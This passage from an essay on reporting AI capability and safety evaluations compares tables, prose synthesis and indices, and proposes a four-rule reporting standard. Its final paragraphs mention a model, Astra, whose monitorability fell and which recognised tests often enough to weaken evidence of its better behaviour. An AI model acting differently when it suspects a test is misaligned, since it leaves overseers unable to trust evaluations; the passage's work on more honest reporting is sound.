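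The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Sarma and colleagues do want concrete triggers for *reassessment*, such as AI completing several-week software projects without help. They also think security measures should respond to demonstrated capabilities, whereas labour policy can wait for visible effects on jobs and wages.

It seems sensible to commit to a safeguard in advance when delay could be dangerous and people know what the safeguard should be. For example, a developer can promise not to release the hypothetical system without adequate biological safeguards. In other cases, it seems sensible to commit only to a review. A government, for instance, can't sensibly promise today to expand retraining by a fixed amount once AI reaches some score on a coding test.

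The table has no row for safeguards, so readers can't use it to judge whether safety has kept up with capability. Its status column also went out of date quickly. It lists AI as well below expert level on ARC-AGI-2 and on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. But Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored roughly 85 percent on ARC-AGI-2 in February 2026, according to an earlier chapter. By September, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), Astra had scored 97.6 percent on FrontierMath's hardest tier. The entries have no dates, so a reader in October could easily mistake the old status for the current one.

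### Written synthesis

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, relies mainly on prose. According to Xavier, it describes AI capabilities as "jagged", meaning that leading systems excel in difficult fields but fail at some tasks that seem simpler, such as certain kinds of counting and spatial reasoning. It groups the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, such as labour disruption and concentration of power.

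Bengio and colleagues also report that companies' safety frameworks, transparency measures and incident reporting became more structured in 2025 and 2026, but that evidence that these work in practice remains limited. They favour using several layers of safeguards because individual ones can fail.

Prose suits this kind of finding because it can state separately that companies have adopted more safeguards and that nobody knows how well they work. A single score for safeguards would have to merge the two claims. Prose also helps legislators decide which problems need a law now and which need more research. They face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma": acting early may lock in poor measures, but waiting may leave people exposed to harm.

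The drawback is that words such as "limited" are hard to compare from one year to the next. Limited evidence could mean two small studies or twenty that disagree. Prose can also be accurate but useless: "Safeguards improved substantially, though unevenly" is true of the invented system, but a reader would not learn from it that biological misuse was the problem.

### Picking a convenient row

Publishing results separately lets people cite only the ones that support their view. The invented system's developer could accurately advertise that its hacking safeguards had doubled, and a critic could accurately reply that its biological ability had doubled too. A table with twenty rows will almost always contain some support for each side.

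An index can prevent this if the publisher fixes the formula before seeing the results. But the publisher can do the same with a profile by fixing its rows in advance and deciding which must appear in the summary. In the invented case, the index would be worse than a selective reader, because the two averages give false reassurance to someone who is trying to be fair.

Keeping the same rows in every report doesn't stop a publisher from leaving out an awkward attribute at the start. An outside body could write the list, but it would also have to choose what to leave out. Readers should at least be able to see last year's list, so that nobody can quietly drop a row when its results get worse.

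### A short reporting standard

Four rules would deal with most of these problems:

1. Start with the profile. Put each dangerous capability next to the safeguards it calls for, and mark any safeguard that nobody has tested.
2. Date every result and give its uncertainty. Say who ran the test, how many attempts they allowed and whether the model seemed to recognise it as a test.
3. In the opening summary, name every attribute that has got worse, and the one that is furthest behind.
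4. If any figure combines attributes, tests or models, state the rule, and say whether another reasonable rule would change the conclusion.

The third rule should use dates to identify the attribute that is furthest behind, because scores and gains can't be compared across different scales. If some capabilities have passed their thresholds without the required safeguards, the one that has gone longest without them is furthest behind. Otherwise, it is the attribute that has gone longest without reaching a new threshold. An attribute that has got worse is easier to identify, because this takes only two results on the same test that differ by more than the margin of error.

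For the invented system, the summary might read: "Biological ability passed its threshold between the 2025 and 2026 tests, but its safeguards score 50, below the 75 that the policy requires. Hacking ability is still below its threshold. No attribute got worse. With both fields weighted equally, average ability and average safeguards each rose by 25 points." This summary puts the safeguard shortfall first and still includes the averages.

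A summary for Astra would begin with its Critical cybersecurity rating and the accompanying limits on access. It would then report that monitorability had fallen and that the model recognised tests often enough to weaken the evidence for its better behaviour.
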